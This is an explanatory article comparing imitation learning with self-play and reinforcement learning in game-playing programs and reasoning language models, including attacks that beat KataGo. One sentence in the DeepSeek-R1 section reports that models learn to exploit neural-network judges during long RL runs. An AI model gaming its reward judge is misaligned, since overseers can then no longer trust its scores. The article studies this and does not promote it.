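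The imitator played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After fine-tuning on videos of the early game, it made 2.5 times as many tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but learned no new skills. Fine-tuning on about 420 hours of paid players building houses led to 213 times as many tables, from a very low base, and the program began to make wooden and stone tools.

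In the RL stage, the agent had ten minutes to work towards a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes. It earned an eighth of a point for each of the first eight logs, 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond one, with further rewards for the items in between. Each run took about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, and included roughly 1.4 million episodes.

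Starting from random weights, the agent earned almost no reward. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from the general imitator, it reached a total reward of about 13 and learned everything up to mining iron ore and building furnaces, but not how to smelt the iron. Starting from the imitator fine-tuned on early-game videos, it reached a reward of 25, making an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, collecting diamonds in almost 20% and making a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. People given the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, so the agent got iron pickaxes and diamonds more often than people did, but made diamond pickaxes much less often.

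A KL penalty was essential here too. The penalty is ρ D_KL(π₀ ‖ π), where π₀ is the fixed imitator and π the policy in training. With the policies in this order, it is large when the new policy gives very low probability to actions the imitator would be likely to take. The weight ρ starts at 0.2 and shrinks by 0.05% per iteration, so after 4,000 iterations it is about 0.027, and the agent is much freer to depart from human play. Without the penalty, progress stopped after 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the imitator could already obtain. Baker and colleagues attribute this to the agent forgetting later skills, such as making a pickaxe, before it got far enough for them to earn a reward.

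An imitator's playing strength was also a poor predictor of how well it would play after fine-tuning. The smallest of three imitators, with 71 million parameters, played best before fine-tuning, but the largest played best after fine-tuning on the house-building games. The largest imitator's own play stopped improving a third of the way through training, yet fine-tuning later versions of it continued to give better results.

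The from-scratch run is a good but imperfect control. It used a bonus for varied actions instead of the KL penalty because it had no imitator to stay close to, and the researchers ran each condition only once. The gap is so large that these details are unlikely to explain it. But the run shows only that this RL method failed with ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and this budget.

### What random play can earn

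The table compares the programs. In the last column, "main run" means that the program itself started from random weights.

| Program and game | Human games | Result against people | Training cost | From-scratch run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon, backgammon | Yes | Strong intermediate level | — | TD-Gammon, with other differences |
| TD-Gammon, backgammon | No | Lost by 1 point in 40 games to a former world champion | 200,000 games for the version without features | Main run |
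| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | No | 2–0 against the world champions | 770 petaflop/s-days | Main run |
| DouZero, dou dizhu | No | — | — | Main run |
| DeepNash, Stratego | No | Third on Gravon | About 500 times that of Ataraxos | Main run |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | No | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against a four-time world champion | 16 GPUs for a week | Main run |
| Generals.io agent | No | 189–67 and 32–18 against the top two players | 4 GPUs for a week | Main run |
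| Suphx, mahjong | Yes, then RL | Above 99.99% of ranked players | — | None known |
| VPT, Minecraft | Yes, then RL | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, against 12% for people | 720 GPUs for nine days, then 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs for six | Yes, with almost no reward |

One possible explanation is that self-play needs human examples when random play rarely earns a reward. Backgammon avoids this problem. Checkers move backwards only when the opponent hits them, so even random games end with a winner, though they take hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. The dice also lead the program into varied positions. According to Tesauro, the network first learned simple rules, such as avoiding exposed checkers, and these were enough to beat a typical beginner.

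Minecraft is at the other extreme, since there is no equally bad opponent to beat. An agent that already faces a tree must attack for 60 steps in a row to get one log. Baker and colleagues put the chance that random play does this at

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}$$

The RL run lasted 16.8 billion frames. Even if every frame had begun a new attempt, the expected number of logs would be about 0.000000015. This estimate is rough, because a real network doesn't press its keys by independent coin flips, but it makes the failure unsurprising. AlphaStar's run without human data fits the same pattern.

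Dota 2 fits this explanation only because of its extra rewards. VPT had extra rewards too, but its run from random weights still failed, so such rewards seem to help only if an unskilled player can reach the first few. Mahjong fits badly because every match produces a score, however poorly people play. If the explanation were right, Suphx could have started from random weights.

### How much fast simulation helps

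Fast, exact simulation makes it practical to learn from very large numbers of games. The Generals.io simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one GPU. VPT's RL run collected 16.8 billion frames in 144 hours, or about 32,000 per second across all its machines. Frames in the two games aren't equivalent, and the VPT figure includes the time its network took to choose actions, but the gap of more than a thousandfold is large enough to allow for both differences. Sokota and colleagues hope for practical uses of their method only on problems with fast, accurate simulators.

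OpenAI Five is the main exception. Its Dota 2 training games ran at about half normal speed, but OpenAI made up for that with between 80,000 and 172,800 CPUs. Fast simulation wouldn't have been enough in Minecraft, where random play with the odds above would take about 900 years to collect its first log even at 40 million attempts per second. Simulation speed seems to determine how much time and hardware it takes to learn without human data once random play earns some useful reward, and it matters much less before then.

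### Games that depend on other people

DORA had trouble with human players because it hadn't learned their conventions, but that doesn't explain why the Minecraft agent needed human examples, since it played alone. Human data can evidently serve two purposes. In Minecraft it helped the agent reach its first rewards, and in Diplomacy the agent learned from it what other players would expect.

Self-play can be enough for a team game if the program supplies the whole team, because the teammates' conventions only have to work with one another. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on its team with copies of one network, and in the dou dizhu tests by Sokota and colleagues, a single program controlled both peasants. But success with such a team doesn't show how well a program would play with a human partner, and the same is true of the record score that Ataraxos reached in Hanabi, the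 cooperative card game.

Mahjong is harder to classify. It has four players, so self-play lacks the guarantee it has in two-player zero-sum games, but the players don't form teams, so Suphx had no partner's conventions to learn. Neither conventions nor scarce rewards clearly explain why it would need to start from human games. Its developers may simply have used them to save training time.

These comparisons can't isolate a cause, because the programs also differ in their algorithms, budgets, hardware and hand-written knowledge. For example, the two Stratego programs both learned without human data, but the stronger one cost a 500th as much to train. A failure to learn a game from scratch may therefore reflect the methods of the time more than the game. The table probably also makes self-play look more successful than it is, since researchers who try to start from scratch and fail may add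 human data and publish only the version that works.

Even VPT's control experiment leaves open whether the videos gave the agent more than a way to collect its first log, because it didn't test simplified actions. Baker and colleagues mention earlier programs that used simplified actions and found diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute attempts, but those programs also learned from demonstrations. A run from random weights with the same rewards and budget, but with a single command for chopping down a tree, would test this.

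## Adversarial tests: weaknesses that self-play left

Ratings and match scores measure a program's average performance against the opponents it meets, who are usually trying to play good moves. They give little information about how it would do against an opponent who plays badly in a way it can't handle. A program that wins 99% of its games against 999 opponents, but only 3% against one who has found a weakness, still averages 98.9% against all 1,000.

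Exploitability measures the worst case instead. For a policy π in a two-player zero-sum game, it is

$$e(\pi) = v - \min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$$

where v is the value of the game and the minimum is π's result against the opponent policy σ that does it the most damage. If u is the chance of winning at Go and the players take each colour equally often, v is 0.5. Exploitability then runs from 0, for perfect play, to 0.5, for a program that some opponent always beats. Nobody can check every possible opponent, but any one of them gives a lower bound. A program that wins only 3% of its games against some opponent has an exploitability of at least 0.47, however high its rating.

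Proofs that self-play reduces exploitability to zero rely on conditions that no Go program meets. Some researchers still expected strong Go programs to be hard to exploit, because they thought rock-paper-scissors cycles become rarer as players improve.

### An attacker trained against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, an open-source program that learned Go by self-play. They trained a second program to beat a copy of KataGo that did not learn during the attack. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

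The attacker's training resembled KataGo's own, with three main changes:

- It played all its games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to copy it.
- On KataGo's turns, the attacker's search sampled moves from KataGo's policy network. It therefore looked for positions that KataGo would misplay, even if a good player would handle them easily.
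- Since the attacker started from random weights, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or to one with more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first attacker this process produced exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points and passed while the attacker still had stray stones in KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules in use, those stones kept the territory from counting. This attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Human players would have agreed to remove the stray stones, but KataGo had trained under these computer rules. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result, the attacker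 lost all 1,000 games.

They then repeated the procedure against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when it used 4,096 simulations per move. Against the unpatched version, the attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 simulations, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. The attacker itself used 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond about 128 simulations. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

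Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute that Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated compute, already won 94% of games against patched KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

### The cyclic group

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The attacker first places a small group that KataGo can surround and kill. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which gives the attack its name. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, which decides the game.

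In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker set up the small group at move 20 and started the encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same liberties several times, because information travels round the ring and the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which moving or recolouring a stone or two broke the ring without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Breaking the ring could change KataGo's evaluation greatly, and a few channels in a late layer of the network responded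 strongly to the change. The ring itself therefore causes the error, but the experiment doesn't show that it does so through double counting.

More search corrects some of these errors. In ten positions where KataGo had missed its last chance to win with 1,600 simulations, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But the attacker learned to set deeper traps as it trained against deeper search. In five positions from games the attacker won against KataGo with a million simulations, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

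The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and over more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it ranked around 17 kyu, also a novice's level. Its search still modeled these human opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points, which would make it the strongest Go player in the world. Elo ratings are misleading here because novices beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals.

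Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and carried it out without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was then the strongest bot on KGS. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. Players had trained with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness before.

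### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with search could beat the original attacker, winning all 400 test games. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against updated networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

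In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table shows the results for their new attackers, which always used 600 simulations per move.

| Defended program | Its simulations per move | Attacker | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attack | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
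| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | New cyclic | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | Final attacker of the series | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | Final attacker of the series | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | Separately trained | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 4,096 | Separately trained | 4% |
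| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It could normally take one back, but the attacker sets up the position so that a rule against repeating an earlier board forbids the recapture, and a dead group comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids, so it has the information to avoid the mistake.

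In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the first of the new cyclic attacks to its training. Against the May network, the gift attack's win rate fell to zero at 512 simulations, and the cyclic attack's fell to 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to adapt an older attacker, which won 75% of its games. Including its earlier training, the attacker used 9% as much compute as KataGo's training.

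In each round of the second defence, KataGo trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 simulations. A separately trained attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won often against a light search but rarely against a deeper one, so the defence made some attacks harder. The defended network was also weaker than the original 2022 network, which won 66% of their games with equal search, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

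The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network evaluates a position from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that the network might learn a local test of a group's safety that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, by self-play from scratch. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 simulations, and it won two of three games against professionals. A cyclic attack beat it too, so convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness. The transformer was trained with only 563 GPU-days of compute and its attacker with 4.7 times as much, counting earlier stages, so the result doesn't show that a transformer can be attacked with little compute.

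A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had a couple of bugs that more training could fix or a wide range of errors. The repairs so far suggest a wide range, since each one worked against the attacks it had trained on but failed against new ones. However, most of the new attacks were still variations on the ring, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

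The newest network attacked in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks the same month, and the tests don't show whether the later ones have the same weakness.

### Whether human games would have helped

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the original attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat both, as well as Sai and FineArt. Wang and colleagues cite a separate team that used a similar method to win 65% of games against an AlphaZero replica that ran 800 simulations per move.

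These results can't show whether human data would have prevented the failure, because none of the tests includes a program known to have started from human games. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. FineArt's code is not public, so Tseng and colleagues can only presume it has a similar design.

The role of self-play is also a conjecture. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may stop exploring. If neither copy can attack a ring, the program has no need to learn to defend one. But they allow that the weakness could come from deep learning in general, and *Beyond the Board*, a summary published by the research institute FAR.AI, mentions the strategic dynamics of Go as another possible cause. The transformer experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the transformer also learned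 by self-play.

An archive of human games probably would not have been enough to teach KataGo to handle cyclic groups, because they are very uncommon in normal play. Even after KataGo trained for over a year on positions chosen to teach it about these groups, slightly different ones still fooled it. People avoid the trap by counting liberties and reading ahead, which game records don't show. A KL penalty towards human play might not help either, since the human-like reference policy would also have been trained on few such positions.

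A direct test would train the same network by self-play twice, once from random weights and once from weights trained to imitate human players. It would then give an attacker the same budget against each of these networks and against the imitation-trained network without self-play.

Training against exploiters addresses the problem more directly than human data does. AlphaStar's exploiter agents looked for weaknesses during training, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did afterwards. Vinyals and colleagues compared whole leagues on a measure of exploitability where higher is better. A league of main agents alone scored 6%, while leagues with exploiters scored at least 35%. In the full run, the main exploiters also became less successful over time, but they faced opponents that kept improving, which is harder than attacking a frozen program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous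 ladder games don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be under repeated play.

### What "superhuman" still means

Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could consistently and deliberately get a much better result than the program does alone by taking over at well-chosen moments. All the Go programs they tested fail, because an amateur could defend against these attacks virtually every time. KataGo is superhuman in that it beats the best people in normal games, but some of its decisions are worse than a beginner's.

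Self-play still made Go programs much stronger on average than imitation alone had, though their worst case remained poor. KataGo would almost certainly win nearly every game against the networks that only copied human moves, so those networks' exploitability is also close to the maximum of 0.5. Self-play also made a winning opponent much harder to find. Any professional could beat the early imitators, but KataGo had been public for three years before a specially trained program showed people how to beat it.

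## Language-model experiments that repeat the comparison

A language model is also a policy, and its moves are tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers first train it to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. This stage, called pretraining, is imitation learning, and it produces a base model. Post-training then adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT), RL, or both. SFT trains the model to imitate selected demonstrations. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a program can check the answer, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Several experiments since 2024 have repeated comparisons that game researchers had already made, but all of them started from models trained on human text.

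### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with RL directly after pretraining (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers left out demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. Silver and colleagues made the same argument for AlphaGo Zero.

For each question, the model writes 16 solutions. A solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one, or if its code passes a set of tests, and another if the reasoning appears between the required tags. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long RL runs. The training rule is close to AlphaGo's, with the game result z replaced by an advantage:

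$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for solution i. This method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward of all solutions to the same question, including solution i, so it needs no value network. AlphaGo's developers got a small improvement by subtracting a value network's estimate from the game result.

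Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and all 16 have the right format. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question.

RL could therefore start only because the base model sometimes succeeded, solving 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). At that rate, if all problems are equally hard, the chance of 16 wrong answers in a row is about 7%. Random play in Minecraft had a chance of about 10^−18 of collecting one log.

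By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems in a single attempt, more than the average human contestant. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. *Transcendence* found the same kind of gain in chess. Training used about 5.3 million solutions (10,400 steps of 512 each), slightly more than the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% came partly from a better policy and partly from more computation per answer. During training, the solutions grew to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. This longer reasoning serves some of the same purpose as search in Go. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens.

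Despite its name, R1-Zero is less like AlphaGo Zero than like the original AlphaGo, which imitated people before its RL stage. R1-Zero's base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this text contained many examples of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned indirectly from systems that had been through post-training. R1-Zero therefore shows that RL can work without a separate set of demonstrations, but it doesn't show that RL can work without human examples.

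### Readable reasoning in R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the formatting tags, so it did not favour staying in one language. DORA, the Diplomacy agent trained without human games, had a similar problem because its reward did not favour the conventions people use.

R1-Zero was trained with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001). Every 400 steps, Guo and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy, so the penalty slowed the model's drift but did not keep it close to human text. Diplodocus, whose reference policy never changed, kept predicting human moves well throughout training.

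To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, from the same base in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand solutions written in a conversational style.
2. RL with R1-Zero's rewards and a further reward for the share of words in the intended language.
3. A second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These combined the model's own best solutions with other material, such as writing tasks.
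4. RL on a broader range of tasks, partly with neural networks that judged helpfulness and safety.

The table compares R1-Zero with R1 after the first, second and fourth stages.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1, stage 1 | R1, stage 2 | R1, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
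| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

Imitation alone, on a few thousand examples, raised the AIME score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, presumably because the model had already learned most of the mathematics and mainly needed to learn to reason at length. A Go network starting from random weights could not have made a comparable gain from a small set of games.

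R1 after stage 2 and R1-Zero roughly correspond to AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, since only the first in each pair learned from demonstrations before RL. R1-Zero did better than the stage 2 model in mathematics and science, but worse in programming and at following instructions. On two of the tests, it also beat the finished R1. These results fit the suspicion that demonstrations can hold RL back, but they are weak evidence. R1's second stage had a shorter limit on solutions than the last part of R1-Zero's training, and it included the language reward, which Guo and colleagues found slightly lowered performance. An olympiad also has few problems, so small differences in its scores mean little.

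R1's language reward, like the KL penalty in piKL, trades some performance for more human-like behaviour. That behaviour also helps an agent win in Diplomacy, but in R1 it benefits the reader, since an automatic checker accepts a correct answer in any mixture of languages.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, is closer in design to AlphaGo Zero, although it too starts from human examples. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a command that transforms that list. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the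 longest branch counts. If two parts need three and seven more tactics, their combined value is −7, not −10, which encourages the program to divide a problem evenly.

A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates the number of steps left, and a search like AlphaZero's uses both outputs. Its training had three stages:

1. Pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
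2. SFT on about 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics from Mathlib, a library of proofs written by people.
3. RL on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from roughly one million problems in ordinary language.

During RL, the program tries to prove or disprove each statement, and the network learns to predict the tactics used in successful attempts. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network imitates the results of its own search. A mistranslated problem can still be used for training, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, not against the original problem.

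AlphaProof's training closely resembles AlphaStar's in two ways. Human data from Mathlib makes up 10% of every training batch, so human data influences the network throughout RL, as it did in AlphaStar. AlphaProof also selects problems much as AlphaStar selected opponents under PFSP's second setting. It spends more time on problems it has solved in only some attempts than on those it always or never solves.

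AlphaProof used far more compute for RL than for SFT, whereas AlphaGo trained mostly by imitation. AlphaGo trained for three weeks by imitation and one day by RL, using the same number of GPUs. AlphaProof's SFT took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one TPU chip running for a day). Its main RL stage took about 80,000, and creating the problems took about 100,000 more. The SFT figure excludes pretraining, which also taught the network by imitation.

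Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes of search per problem and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours. Adding test-time RL raised this to 58.3%, using 500 TPU-days per problem. In test-time RL, a language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before trying the original again.

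At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program, solved the geometry problem, and both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. Together the programs scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Unlike the human contestants, they needed experts to translate the non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two or three days. Another language model guessed the answers to problems that asked for one.

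The olympiad result shows how much RL can improve a network that starts from human proofs, but not whether those proofs were necessary, because Hubert and colleagues report no version that started from random weights. Such a version would first have to find valid Lean commands by chance, a problem similar to the Minecraft agent's difficulty in getting its first log.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

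R1-Zero's much higher score could mean that it learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate these explanations with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is

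$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving problem A and a 2% chance of solving problem B. After RL, the chances are 80% and 0.01%. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 3.5% to 40%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the average chance of solving it at least once is 96% for the base model and only 51% for the RL model, because the RL model has almost stopped producing the solution to B.

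Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions that other developers had trained by RL. For programming and images, the starting models had already been through some post-training. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when the models had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL version with 128 attempts.

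Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 questions it solved, and the RL model had one for 23 of its 25. The same pattern appeared in programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by guessing.

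AlphaGo had the same trade-off. Its RL policy played better than the policy trained to imitate human experts, but guided the search less well. Search needs good candidates to choose from, and pass@k measures whether at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL methods can do, and they contrast this with Go, where RL discovered new strategies. As further evidence, they report that the base model already assigned a reasonable probability to the solutions the RL model wrote. The number of attempts, k, matters for this argument because, as they point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. A random Go policy that chooses among 250 moves would reproduce a particular sequence of 75 moves about once in 10^180 attempts, so nobody would say it could already play like AlphaGo Zero. The base models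 needed only 128 to 1,024 attempts, so it is reasonable to say they could already solve those problems.

The conclusion applies to the models that Yue and colleagues tested, most of which had fairly short or narrow RL training. One programming model had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems, compared with 10,400 steps for R1-Zero. In response, Nvidia researchers trained a small model for longer and on a wider range of tasks in *ProRL* (2025), using a KL penalty and periodically updating its reference policy. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the base model failed to solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if the training follows a suitable curriculum.

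In AlphaProof, RL did more than make existing solutions easier to find, which also counts against a general limit on what RL can add. After RL, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. It trained on 80 million problems and used search to find solutions that its network would rarely have generated alone, whereas the models in Yue and colleagues' study learned only from solutions they sampled directly. The two results are compatible if RL needs a way to find unlikely solutions before it can learn from them.

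Yue and colleagues also extended a model's range by training it on solutions written by a stronger model (distillation). Similarly, Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer learned from Stockfish and outperformed networks that had copied people. With a better teacher, imitation can thus teach a model things that a short RL run does not.

### Cards with changed values

Another dispute concerns what models learn from each method. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt included the new rule. A model that had learned to follow the stated rule should still do well, while one that had memorised the training rule should fail.

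The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model by SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. They ran a similar experiment on street navigation, training the model with compass directions and testing it with left and right. The table gives success rates for the card games and the share of correct steps for navigation.

| Test with a changed rule | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
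|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

More SFT harmed performance in every case. RL improved performance modestly in the card game, where the model still failed about 85% of the time. The gain depended heavily on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. With up to ten checks, RL improved performance under the new card rule by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 with one check.

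SCC had shown a similar difference in StarCraft II, where RL greatly improved its results even on maps and against races it had not encountered during RL. But SCC's imitator was a weaker player overall, so that comparison gives less evidence about memorisation than the changed card rule does.

Chu and colleagues also tried RL without the initial SFT stage, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker could not parse, so it received no useful reward, like the Minecraft agent that started from random weights. DeepSeek's base model evidently did not have this problem. RL also failed when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT and kept applying the old rule.

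Later studies dispute the title's claim about SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of SFT's failure to generalize to training with a single fixed set of instructions, because a model can fit such data without learning to use the instructions. When the instructions were more varied and the demonstrations included the reasoning, SFT matched or surpassed RL on the study's benchmarks. These included arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers and puzzles larger than those used in training.

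The amount of training also affects the comparison. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance on other kinds of tasks first fell during SFT on long chains of reasoning, then recovered and finally exceeded the base model's. A comparison that stops during the dip will underrate SFT, just as AlphaStar's short ablation may have underrated the agent without human data. The paper also reports that low-quality solutions hurt performance broadly, while verified ones improved it even outside mathematics.

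*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could generalise better than RL when it was given a carefully mixed set of demonstrations and as many sampled solutions as RL had used. The study attributes this partly to data that covered more of the rarely used ways to solve a problem. AlphaStar's developers had a related aim when they used human build orders to keep uncommon strategies in the agent's training.

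These studies show that Chu and colleagues' result depends on the demonstrations, so it can't support a general rule that imitation memorises and RL generalises. None of them shows that the original measurements were wrong.

### Self-play and chess

A language model can also play against itself, but the opponent has to make the task harder in a useful way. In SPIN, a 2024 method, a model learns to prefer human answers to those written by its previous version. The process stops when the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, so SPIN has the same goal as ordinary imitation despite the self-play.

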